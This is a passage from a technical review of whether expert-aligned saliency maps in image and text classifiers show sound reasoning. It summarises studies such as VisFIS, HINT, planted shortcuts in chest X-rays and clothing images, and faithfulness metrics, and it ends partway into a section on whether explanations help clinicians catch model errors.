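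If this view is right, plausible explanations should go with correct answers when the explanations are faithful, and not otherwise, which researchers can check. Even on this view, a match doesn't show that the model used the evidence correctly. The match would still count if the model lowered its score for cardiomegaly as the heart got wider.

### The VisFIS experiments

The main evidence comes from Ying and colleagues' 2022 experiments with VisFIS, the method that combines several training objectives based on marked regions. They used three datasets of questions about images. CLEVR-XAI contains scenes of simple shapes, generated by a program that also supplies exact masks of the objects each question is about. GQA uses photographs, with relevant objects identified from the program that generated each question. Only VQA-HAT records what people chose to look at, by having them use a mouse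 to deblur parts of the image.

For each dataset, the researchers made one test set like the training data and another with different usual answers to each type of question. They trained UpDn, an attention-based network, on all three datasets. They trained LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on images and text, only on CLEVR-XAI, because its pretraining included material from the other two. The table gives accuracy without and with VisFIS. For VQA-HAT, it leaves out the easier question types.

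| Model and dataset | Training questions | Familiar test: labels only | Familiar test: VisFIS | Shifted test: labels only | Shifted test: VisFIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | 83,000 | 71.4% | 72.8% | 36.8% | 43.8% |
| UpDn, GQA | 101,000 | 51.8% | 54.8% | 31.8% | 34.9% |
| UpDn, VQA-HAT | 36,000 | 37.5% | 38.8% | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI | 83,000 | 86.9% | 87.4% | 73.8% | 74.8% |

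VisFIS helped most on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions, where it raised accuracy by seven points. Part of that gain came from hiding random regions during training, which requires no marks and raised accuracy to 39.1% by itself. The remaining 4.7 points depended on real marks, as a control with random marks confirmed.

To find out why accuracy improved, Ying and colleagues scored the explanation for every prediction. They measured plausibility as the rank correlation between the model's scores for the objects and the marks. They measured faithfulness in two ways, by removing objects and watching the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$. If $x_{\text{top}}$ keeps only the objects that the explanation ranks highest, and $x_{\text{rest}}$ keeps only the others, then

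$$\text{sufficiency} = p_{\hat y}(x) - p_{\hat y}(x_{\text{top}}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p_{\hat y}(x) - p_{\hat y}(x_{\text{rest}})$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because the top objects are enough to preserve the answer, and high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without them. Neither score uses human marks. The researchers averaged each over the top 10%, 25% and 50% of objects, then sorted the predictions into three groups:

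| Faithfulness group | Sufficiency | Share of predictions | Comprehensiveness | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Below 0.01 | 53% | 0.40 or more | 27% |
| Middle | 0.01 to 0.25 | 25% | 0.20 to 0.40 | 41% |
| Worst | 0.25 or more | 21% | Below 0.20 | 32% |

### Plausibility, faithfulness and correct answers

Ying and colleagues found little connection between a model's average plausibility and its accuracy. For UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation was 0.14 ± 0.19, which is compatible with no relationship.

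The results were different for individual predictions. The researchers took about 4 million test predictions from the same set of models and fitted curves for the probability of a correct answer. When an explanation was highly faithful, the answer had about a 90% chance of being correct if the explanation was as plausible as possible, and about a 12.5% chance if it was as implausible as possible. For unfaithful explanations, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy. The pattern was sometimes weaker for LXMERT and for the other datasets, but its direction was always the same.

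The two results are compatible because models differed in how faithful their implausible explanations were. In models with low average plausibility, 51% of the least plausible explanations were in the worst group for sufficiency. These explanations showed little about what the model had used, and the answers were often right. In models with middling plausibility, 85% of the least plausible explanations were in the best group for sufficiency. Here an implausible explanation usually meant that the model had used the wrong objects, and the answers were often wrong. Averaging over each model's predictions hid this difference.

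A developer who chose the most plausible version of UpDn on CLEVR-XAI would have passed over the most accurate one, VisFIS. VisFIS had an average plausibility of 22.67 (a rank correlation of about 0.23), compared with 28.82 for the model trained on labels alone. Training only with the alignment loss raised plausibility to 37.20 and accuracy on the shifted questions to 41.6%. Training the model to answer from the marked objects alone lowered plausibility to 16.27 but still raised accuracy to 40.9%.

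In a rough medical parallel, Jin and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to a network that graded brain tumours from MRI scans with about 88% accuracy. They measured how well each heatmap matched the tumour's outline, giving more weight to the types of scan that mattered most to the network. For 12 methods, the scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers, but the two sets of scores overlapped so much that Jin and colleagues doubted a doctor could use them to spot a mistake. Poor faithfulness could explain this, since the same methods also did badly on tests of whether they identified what the network used.

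### What the correlations cannot show about cause

Ying and colleagues consider their trends consistent with the view that correct answers come from human-like reasoning, but they say the trends are not necessarily causal. For example, a large, unobstructed object might be easy to identify, easy for the attribution method to highlight, and easy to answer questions about. Plausible explanations and correct answers would then occur together even if neither caused the other. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites a similar warning that a reasonable-looking heatmap may reflect the model's accuracy rather than the explanation's faithfulness.

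The model's confidence could also produce part of the pattern. A prediction made with 30% confidence can't lose 40 points, so the best group for comprehensiveness contains only predictions made with at least 40% confidence, which are probably more accurate anyway. Comparing plausible and implausible explanations at the same level of confidence would help separate the two effects.

The 4 million predictions are also not fully independent, because the two test sets contain about 43,000 questions and each question appears roughly 90 times, answered by different trained models. The 90% and 12.5% figures are values at the ends of fitted curves, where there may be few cases.

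CLEVR-XAI differs most from medicine in how completely the marked regions cover the relevant evidence. Its masks show exactly which objects a question is about, so a model that uses other objects should usually get the answer wrong. A radiologist's outline may leave out useful evidence, and a model that relies on that evidence could be right even though its faithful heatmap doesn't match the outline. The 12.5% figure would probably be much higher in medicine.

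### When training produced the match

On this view, a match is weaker evidence if the developer trained the model to produce it. In the earlier example of such training, 95% of sound models and 85% of models with shortcuts matched the experts, so a match raised an observer's probability that the model was sound from 0.50 to only 0.53. If the two match rates had been 80% and 20% without the training, a match would have raised the probability to $0.80/(0.80+0.20) = 0.80$. All the numbers in this example are invented.

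A mismatch keeps most of its value as evidence after training. Before training, a mismatch would have lowered the probability that the model was sound from 50% to 20%. After training, only 5% of sound models and 15% of models with shortcuts fail to match, so a mismatch lowers the probability to 25%. Developers would see fewer mismatches, but each would still be a good reason to investigate.

The calculation assumes that training leaves the share of sound models at one half. If the training works, that share should rise. For a match to give a probability of 0.80 again, training would have to raise it to 78%. The match would then add only two percentage points, and the rest of the confidence would depend on evidence that the training had worked. The calculation also treats a match as a yes or no and takes the match rates as known.

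A trained match can keep its value if a faithfulness test removes most of the misleading heatmaps. Suppose that the shortcut lies outside the expert's marks, so a model that relies on it can match only with an unfaithful heatmap, while the matching heatmaps of sound models are faithful. If a test passes 90% of faithful heatmaps and 20% of unfaithful ones, a match that also passes the test gives

$$\frac{0.95\times0.90}{0.95\times0.90 + 0.85\times0.20} = 0.83$$

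On this view, nearly all the evidence comes from the test of whether the explanation is faithful. That test would not reveal a model's reliance on pacemaker wires in front of the heart, because a faithful heatmap of that model would also match the human explanation.

Another check is to use a held-out attribution method, one that the training did not use, though that method needs its own faithfulness test. If the alignment loss had changed only the trained heatmaps, match rates on the held-out method might stay near 80% and 20%, and a match there would be about as strong evidence as before. VisFIS is a partial example. Its loss used input gradients, but Ying and colleagues scored the CLEVR-XAI explanations with a method that hides all objects except one and records the model's output. The alignment term may have improved the match between gradients and marks without improving the match on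 this measure, which could partly explain why VisFIS scored below the baseline.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also objects on ethical grounds to training for plausibility. People sometimes give explanations to persuade, and sometimes ask for them to check whether the other person understands. A system trained to be convincing produces explanations meant to persuade, even when its user wants to check its understanding.

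### Disagreement about how to measure faithfulness

The conditional argument needs a trustworthy test of faithfulness, and researchers disagree about what such a test should measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An invented example shows how. A model is 90% confident in a diagnosis, and two explanations each highlight one region of the X-ray:

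| Highlighted region | Confidence with only this region | Confidence without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Lung bases | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The heart explanation is more faithful by sufficiency (lower is better), while the lung explanation is more faithful by comprehensiveness (higher is better). Both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a highlighted region is ambiguous, because it could mean that the region is enough for the model's answer or that the answer depends on it. They conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement, and that people have to justify their choice of measure by how they will use the explanation.

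VisFIS shows the same conflict in practice. When given only the top-ranked objects, the CLEVR-XAI model trained on labels alone lost an average of 35 percentage points of confidence, while the VisFIS model lost none. VisFIS therefore made the explanations far more faithful by the sufficiency measure. But comprehensiveness worsened, falling from 48 points to 30. The comparison is also uneven, because the VisFIS model had trained on images with objects replaced by rows of −1s, the same replacement used in the tests. The other model may have lost some of its confidence because it was unfamiliar with such inputs.

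Someone worried about shortcuts needs to measure both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because they detect different faults. Suppose a heatmap highlights only the heart, but the model also uses a hospital's marker. If the model needs both, it will lose confidence when it sees the heart alone, which gives a poor sufficiency score. If either is enough, it will stay confident when the heart is removed, which gives a poor comprehensiveness score. A match therefore needs good scores on both measures for the same image, since good averages over a dataset could come from different images.

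Tests by Jin and colleagues gave even more conflicting results. They generated brain scans with artificial tumours and trained a network on two types of scan. When the two indicated different tumour grades, the network almost always predicted the grade shown on the contrast-enhanced scan, so a faithful heatmap of that scan should fall on the tumour. Guided backpropagation did best of the 16 methods, with 49% of its attribution inside the tumour, although it had failed the original randomisation check. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's responses to altered inputs, put only 5% there, but it did best when the researchers removed features in order of importance and measured how quickly accuracy fell. SHAP, the best method in the planted-cue tests by Zhou and colleagues, was among the least faithful in the VisFIS experiments. A method's good result in one setting is therefore weak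 support for using it in another.

Some measures also give high scores to explanations that are obviously wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, cites a deliberately absurd heatmap method called Fake-CAM that outscored leading methods on existing measures. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can greatly raise sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing a model's predictions or explanations on ordinary text. Even randomly chosen words can then outscore standard methods. This is possible because text with words removed looks unlike ordinary text, so a model can behave differently on it.

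Faithfulness scores, like match scores, therefore lose their value as evidence once developers optimise for them. In the Bayesian example, if training raised the pass rate of unfaithful heatmaps from 20% to 80%, the probability that the model is sound would fall from 0.83 to 0.56. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. This makes an unfaithful heatmap less likely to pass by chance, but someone still has to decide which disagreements matter.

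### Correct answers and sound reasoning

The VisFIS analysis compares explanations with correct answers, but one correct answer doesn't show that the model reasoned soundly, because a model can guess, or answer "yellow" to a question about bananas without using the picture. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) tested for this directly in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*. They ran each model with every object in the image, with only the objects relevant to the question, and with only the irrelevant ones. An answer passed if it stayed the same with only the relevant objects and changed with only the irrelevant ones.

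On GQA, UpDn answered 58% of the questions correctly, but nearly three quarters of those answers failed the test. Training with VisFIS raised accuracy to 60% and reduced the share of correct answers that failed to about two thirds. More than a third of the answers that passed were wrong, though some of these may have been reasonable, because the dataset can count "boy" as an error when the listed answer is "man".

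On familiar questions, answers that failed were almost as likely to be correct as answers that passed. The gap widened when the usual answers changed. The percentages below follow from the ratios of correct to incorrect answers that Reich and colleagues report for the smaller GQA dataset used in the VisFIS experiments:

| Model | Familiar questions: passed | Familiar questions: failed | Shifted questions: passed | Shifted questions: failed |
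|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 57% correct | 53% correct | 44% correct | 30% correct |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 58% correct | 55% correct | 46% correct | 32% correct |

This supports the idea that relying on relevant evidence matters, particularly when patterns learned from the training data no longer hold. It also shows why accuracy on familiar data is a poor substitute for evidence about reasoning. The difference between passing and failing answers is far smaller than the gap between 90% and 12.5% in the VisFIS analysis, although the two studies used different tests, and these figures come from different images.

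Like match scores, the test is unreliable when the annotations are incomplete. If a question is about the colour of a football team's shirts and the annotations include only one player, the other players count as irrelevant. A model that reads the colour from them will give the same answer and so fail the test, even though it used good evidence.

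## Does training on expert saliency change what a model relies on?

If a model is trained on expert marks and its heatmaps then cover the right regions, the model may have started to rely on those regions, or the training may have changed only the heatmaps. Higher accuracy on unfamiliar data is some evidence that the model's reliance changed, since a model that has dropped a shortcut should do better where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. But accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the marks. Researchers have therefore repeated the training with meaningless marks, checked the results with attribution methods not used in training, and planted shortcuts that they could later remove.

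### Random marks that worked as well as human ones

HINT and the similar method by Wu and Mooney both raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP v2, a set of questions about images in which the most common answers differ between training and test. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the human marks caused these gains. They trained the same network with human marks, with inverted marks that treated the irrelevant regions as the most important, and with random marks. Without any marks, the network answered 40.1% of the test questions and 84.0% of the training questions correctly.

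| Marks used in training | HINT: test | HINT: training questions | Wu and Mooney: test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 73.9% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 71.2% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout | 48.1% | 72.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, new on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 71.9% | 49.2% |

The differences between kinds of marks were not statistically significant. The HINT models also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. The version with human marks agreed with the other HINT models on 90% to 92% of questions, and with the untreated network on 84%.

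Shrestha and colleagues think the training helped because it made the network rely less on language patterns it had learned. Nearly all of HINT's gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41% to 65%. "No" was the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so anything that weakened the network's tendency to answer "no" would help. The drop in training accuracy fits this explanation. HINT with human marks also lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on a related dataset where the usual answers are the same in training and test, although a network that had learned to use the picture better should have improved.

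If forgetting was enough, then a penalty without any marks should work as well. Shrestha and colleagues wrote one that pulls the score of every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(p, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p, \mathbf{0})$$

Here $p$ is the list of scores for all possible answers, $y$ is the list of correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual task loss applied to each answer separately. With this penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, the network scored 48.9% on the test.

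Training on human marks raised the rank correlation between HINT's saliency and people's from 0.01 to 0.10, while random marks raised it to about 0.05. But 0.10 is still very low, and for 70% of the correct answers, the region that most influenced the network was not among the three that people considered most relevant. The experiment therefore shows that HINT's gain in accuracy didn't come from a better match with human saliency, though a much closer match might have had an effect that this experiment couldn't detect.

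### The same control applied to VisFIS

Ying and colleagues used the random-marks control two years later, and this time the random marks didn't help. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions, VisFIS scored 43.8% with human marks and 33.3% with random ones, while a network trained on labels alone scored 36.8%. A general weakening of language habits can't explain why only the human marks helped, so VisFIS must have learned something from them.

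VisFIS combines four objectives, however, and Ying and colleagues also gave random marks to one objective at a time, leaving human marks for the other three:

| Objective with random marks | Accuracy on shifted questions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
| Sufficiency (answer from the marked objects alone) | 36.7% |
| Alignment (match the saliency to the marks) | 39.6% |
| Uncertainty (no confident answer from the unmarked objects) | 41.9% |
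| Invariance (no saliency on the unmarked objects) | 44.2% |

Most of the damage came from the sufficiency objective, which alters the input. With random marks, it often hides the objects a question is about while still training the network to give the right answer, which probably teaches the network to guess from the question's wording. The failed control is therefore strong evidence that the marks matter when they determine the network's input. The invariance penalty, which acts on the explanation, worked just as well with random marks.

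Used alone, the alignment objective raised accuracy on the shifted questions by 4.8 points, more than any other single objective. But adding it to the sufficiency objective raised accuracy only from 40.9% to 41.6%, although the match with the human marks more than doubled. The network had apparently already learned from the altered inputs most of what alignment could teach it.

In tests that removed objects, alignment only partly changed the network's behaviour. After training with the alignment loss alone, accuracy from the marked objects rose from 49% to 61%, so the network made better use of them. But its average confidence when it saw only the unmarked objects also rose, from 55% to 64%, although it should have fallen. Hiding random objects during training, without any human marks, raised accuracy from the marked objects further, to 74%.

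### Satisfying the loss in a single layer

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found that a network can satisfy an alignment loss without changing much else. They trained a language model to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, using highlighted words as the marks. Their main alignment loss acted on the attention weights of the model's top layer, a common choice because these weights take very little computation.

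Top-layer attention is easy to change because it selects positions in the text, and by the top layer a position no longer stands for a single word. Each layer of a transformer mixes information between positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review contains the word "gripping", which annotators highlighted, and the name of a director, which they did not:

1. In a lower layer, the position of "gripping" takes 10% of its content from its own word and 90% from the director's name.
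2. In the top layer, all the attention goes to the position of "gripping".
3. Top-layer attention therefore gives "gripping" a score of 1 and the name a score of 0, which is a perfect match with the annotators.
4. Multiplying the weights of the two layers gives 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 for "gripping" and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the name.

The alignment loss in this example is zero, so it does not push the model to stop using the name. A method that follows information through every layer would reveal that the model still uses it. Ferreira and colleagues call such methods global and used several as held-out checks, including DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through the whole network.

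They also trained models on a global method. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers roughly as in step 4, is cheap enough to use in an alignment loss. With an ordinary weighted sum of the two losses, training barely moved the rollout scores. The researchers then forced a match by turning the explanation loss into a constraint:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

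They set the bound $b$ close to the lowest explanation loss a model could reach if it ignored the labels. The table gives F1 for classifying reviews and AUROC for agreement with the highlighted words. The AUROC is multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 50. All scores are averages over 15 training runs.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | DecompX (held out) | F1, familiar reviews | F1, Yelp reviews |
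|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Alignment of top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 95.1 |
| Same, with the match forced | 87.6 | 28.2 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Alignment of attention rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 |
| Same, with the match forced | 63.2 | 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 92.4 |

Training top-layer attention to match the annotators more than doubled its agreement with them, while the agreement of DecompX attributions stayed at 58.4. A layer-by-layer comparison showed that only the top layer had changed. Forcing an even closer match didn't help, because the lower layers could still move information between words.

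Forcing rollout to match the highlights raised agreement for every method the researchers checked, including DecompX. To satisfy this constraint, the model had to limit what unmarked words contributed in the lower layers too, so it probably came to rely more on the highlighted words. But its F1 fell by about three points on familiar reviews and two on Yelp. Unmarked words such as "but" and "almost" express no sentiment themselves but can reverse the meaning of a review, so a model that has to ignore them will make mistakes. The constraint may also have been too strict, because it left the model little room to depart from incomplete highlights. Ferreira and colleagues suggest looking for the amount of agreement that helps.

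Aligning top-layer attention improved F1 slightly on all four collections of unfamiliar reviews, by up to two points. The held-out scores had hardly changed, so the improvement probably did not come from the model relying more on the highlighted words. Ferreira and colleagues noticed that the extra loss mainly prevented the occasional training run that generalised badly. This resembles the forgetting effect in HINT, where an added loss helped for reasons unrelated to its purpose.

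This evidence is indirect, because DecompX is an attribution method and could be wrong. Aligning top-layer attention did modestly raise the score on one other held-out method, ALTI, from 59.0 to 64.5. A more direct test would be to remove the highlighted words or change a cue that the researchers knew the model had used.

### X-rays with a reversed shortcut

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues had already changed cues in this way for chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). They expected heatmaps to show which models would generalise, but came to doubt this.

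In the first task, the model had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospital collections. In the training data, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, so the model could use differences between hospitals as a shortcut. In the test data, 90% came from the other collection. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction the X-rays had passed through the patient, which changes how the whole image looks. For pneumonia, the marks were boxes around the affected areas. For the heart, the researchers used a simple circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier models had relied on patients' shoulders.

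They compared several ways of using the marks. The simplest trained the model on masked images, with the pixels outside the marks shuffled. Another, ActDiff, showed the model both the original image $x$ and the masked image, and penalised any difference between its internal representations $h$ of the two:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big\|h(x_{\text{masked}}) - h(x)\big\|_2$$

An adversarial version trained a second network to tell the two representations apart, and trained the main network to make that impossible. GradMask and the penalty by Ross and colleagues acted on the explanation, by discouraging gradients outside the marks. The table shows AUROC on the test images and the intersection over union between the marks and the input gradients, averaged over ten training runs:

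| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty by Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The pneumonia model trained on labels alone had an AUROC of 0.20, far worse than guessing, which shows that it relied heavily on the view, a cue that pointed to the wrong answer in the test. ActDiff raised the AUROC to 0.68, although the overlap with the boxes fell slightly. GradMask produced the best overlap, but its AUROC was no better than guessing. That is still much higher than 0.20, so GradMask presumably weakened the shortcut, but the model hadn't learned to recognise pneumonia well enough to do better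 than guessing.

ActDiff and GradMask improved both the score and the overlap on heart size, as supporters of matching would expect. But training on masked images gave the best score with a slightly worse overlap, and those models' heatmaps highlighted the shoulders even more than before. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the marked regions may respond to similar patterns outside them. A gradient can therefore be large in a region that the model never learned to associate with the disease.

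The gains also depended on the data containing a shortcut to remove. When the researchers trained and tested on pneumonia images in which the view was unrelated to the disease, training with labels alone scored 0.76, ActDiff scored 0.60, and masked images scored 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The boxes evidently left out something useful, such as healthy lung for comparison.

These results come from small datasets with extreme reversals. The researchers also chose their training settings using validation images in which the shortcut was already reversed, which a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut couldn't do.

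### Planted shortcuts and direct tests of reliance

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured reliance more directly. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and trained networks to name the garment. They added one of three shortcuts to the images: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with each garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. One of the two test sets used random shortcuts, which would match 10% of the time because there were ten kinds of garment.

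The marks were exact outlines of the garments. The researchers used them to test the four VisFIS objectives, separately and together, on a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The main results below are for the convolutional network, and the transformer's results were similar.

Alignment and invariance, which act on the explanation, raised the attribution mass on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by no more than 1.6 points. The sufficiency objective, which here meant extra training on images of the garment alone, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the heatmaps less. The alignment and invariance losses used input gradients, and attribution mass on the garment increased more under closely related attribution methods than under occlusion, SHAP and LIME. Ferreira and colleagues had found a more extreme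 version of the same pattern in text.

To find out what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues tested them on images that contained only the garment, on a plain background, and on images that contained only the shortcut. They subtracted one accuracy from the other:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{garment only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

A network that identifies 60% of garments shown alone and gives the matching answer for 90% of coloured squares shown alone has a $\Phi$ of −30 points, and depends more on the square than on the garment. $\Phi$ alone can mislead, because it also rises when a network gets worse at using the shortcut without getting better at recognising clothes. The uncertainty objective sometimes reduced both accuracies, so the researchers also looked at each one separately.

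When trained on labels alone, the convolutional network relied more on the coloured square than on the garment, even when the two matched in only half of the training images. The sufficiency objective shifted its reliance towards the garment most reliably, both for squares and for backgrounds that nearly always matched. The alignment and invariance objectives had smaller, less consistent effects. No objective reliably reduced reliance on the colour cast, which tints the garment as well as its surroundings and so remains in an image of the garment alone.

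The garment-only test favours the sufficiency objective, which trains on the same kind of image with the same plain background, so some of its advantage there may come from familiarity. Accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts is a fairer comparison, and sufficiency also did best on that. But the researchers chose each objective's weight $\lambda$ by its accuracy on those same test images, so all the accuracy gains are best cases and would probably have been smaller if the weights had been chosen without access to those images.

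### When behaviour improves and faithfulness falls

In one case, the training worked by most measures. The shortcut was the coloured square, which matched the garment in 95% of the training images, and the network trained on all four objectives together. The network became more accurate with random shortcuts, recognised more garments shown alone, and responded less to the square alone. Its heatmaps also moved towards the garment, but they became less faithful on the measure that Dembinsky and colleagues used.

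That measure compares two ways of degrading an image. One replaces the highest-scoring parts first, and the other replaces the lowest-scoring parts first. If the heatmap is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first sequence and late in the second. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the original prediction survives step $i$ when the highest-scoring parts go first, and 0 if it doesn't, and let $L_i$ be the same for the reverse order. Over $n$ steps, the score is

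$$\text{score} = \sum_{i} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

The weight $w_i$ is largest for the early steps. With 20 steps, the eleventh counts for only an eighth as much as the first.

Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the fall occurred because training changed the heatmap more than it changed the network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before training 90% of the network's output is due to the square, and the heatmap also attributes 90% to it. After training, 50% of the output is due to the square, but the heatmap attributes only 20% to it. The network has improved and the heatmap looks much better, but the heatmap, which was accurate before training, now understates the network's reliance on the square by 30 percentage points.

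A developer can't use faithfulness to judge whether the training helped, because the faithful heatmap belonged to the worse network. A similar thing happened with background shortcuts at 95%, where training on garments alone improved accuracy and reliance while the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods. This doesn't refute the view that a match counts only when the explanation is faithful. That view correctly implies that the better network's heatmap deserves less trust than its appearance suggests.

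### Why alignment worked for VisFIS and hardly at all in 2026

Ying and colleagues gained 4.8 points from the alignment loss alone, while Dembinsky and colleagues gained at most 1.6 from the same kind of loss. Part of the gap comes from how they reported their results, since the 4.8 is for one network on one dataset and the 1.6 is an average that includes weak shortcuts, where there was little to correct.

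The networks also received different inputs. In CLEVR-XAI, the network received each image as about 15 objects, each described by a list of numbers, so moving saliency from one object to another means changing how the network responds to whole objects. The 2026 networks received pixels, whose gradients are noisier and may be easier to rearrange without affecting the answer.

The marks also taught the networks different things. If a question is about the colour of the small cube behind the sphere, a network that can't find that cube will fall back on common answers. A mark on the cube shows it where to look. The clothing images each had only one garment, so finding it was probably not the hard part. There, the saliency loss had to make the network stop using a cue that worked almost every time, while the task loss kept rewarding that cue.

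The attribution method used in the loss may also have mattered. For alignment alone, Ying and colleagues got their best result with Expected Gradients, which averages gradients at random points between the input and other training inputs. The plain gradient did best only when they combined all the objectives. Dembinsky and colleagues followed the overall recommendation to use the plain gradient, although they trained for alignment alone. In the earlier example of a hospital's marker whose effect had levelled off, the plain gradient gave the marker a score of 0. Averaging along the path from an image with neither feature would give the marker 1.0 and the expert's feature 0.1, matching the effect of removing each one. A loss based on such an average is harder to satisfy with a locally flat response. In the VisFIS tuning runs, though, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point,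 so the choice between them can't explain much of the gap.

Neither study varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. The difference in what the models learned from the marks seems the most likely reason, since it also explains the success of sufficiency in 2026. Once the shortcut is removed from some training images, the task loss no longer rewards using it on those images.

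### When the training changes reliance

Whether the training works can depend on how accurate the marks are. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argued that earlier negative results on questions about images were partly due to bad data. An object detector had prepared the images, but it had correctly found everything the question was about for only 30% of the training questions in one large dataset. The usual method chose which objects to mark by their position alone. It selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 had the right content. An alignment loss therefore often trained networks to rely on the wrong thing.

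Reich and Schultz corrected the objects and marks used in training, and tested on shifted questions for which the detector had found all the relevant content. The table gives the gain in percentage points over the same network trained without the method:

| Method | Usual training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +6.3 |
| Alignment of attention | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| Wu and Mooney | +0.2 | +1.8 |
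| HINT | −1.1 | +1.6 |

When they corrected the objects but still chose the marks by position, every method gained less than with fully corrected marks. If the methods worked only by disrupting language habits, the quality of the marks shouldn't have mattered. Most methods also made the networks rely more on relevant objects, as measured by removing objects from the input. Alignment losses can therefore change what a model relies on under good conditions, but those conditions are demanding. Correcting the objects without using any of these methods raised accuracy by 6.6 points, about as much as the best method added. The benefits were inconsistent on a second dataset, which had sparser annotations and marks that came from people deblurring pictures.

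Altering the inputs has the better record for removing shortcuts, provided the shortcut lies outside the marks, so that a developer can hide it and keep the evidence. In chest X-rays, this could work for a hospital's marker in the corner, but not for pacemaker wires in front of the heart, which lie inside the marks. Scanner differences that affect the whole image resemble the colour cast, which no objective removed reliably.

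The marks must also contain enough evidence for the task. Forcing a language model to rely on highlighted words lowered its F1, and training on pneumonia boxes alone left a model performing no better than chance when there was no shortcut to remove. Similarly, a model that sees only the outlined heart can't judge whether it is enlarged by comparing it with the width of the chest. An outline meant for training would have to include the chest wall, but a radiologist asked to mark the abnormality would probably outline only the heart.

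## Do human-like explanations help people spot a faulty model?

Human-like heatmaps can protect patients only if they help the people who see them reject a model's wrong answers. A doctor usually has only the X-ray, the answer and perhaps a heatmap, and can't hide parts of the X-ray to see whether the answer changes, as a developer can. An auditor who reviews a sample of cases is often in the same position, and laws that require human oversight depend on such people being able to catch mistakes.

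Studies often mix three outcomes: whether people like an explanation, whether they trust the model, and whether they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept a model's wrong answers.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Attribution methods were often associated with more favorable opinions among clinicians, but their effect on decisions and over-reliance was less clear. In several studies, explanations based on example cases or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and objective measures. The reviewers excluded 90 papers at the final stage because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

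Even a rise in people's accuracy doesn't show that they have become better at spotting mistakes. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions and is right in a share $p$ of cases. People accept a share $a_R$ of its right answers and $a_W$ of its wrong ones, and choose the opposite answer whenever they reject. Their accuracy is

$$p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W)$$

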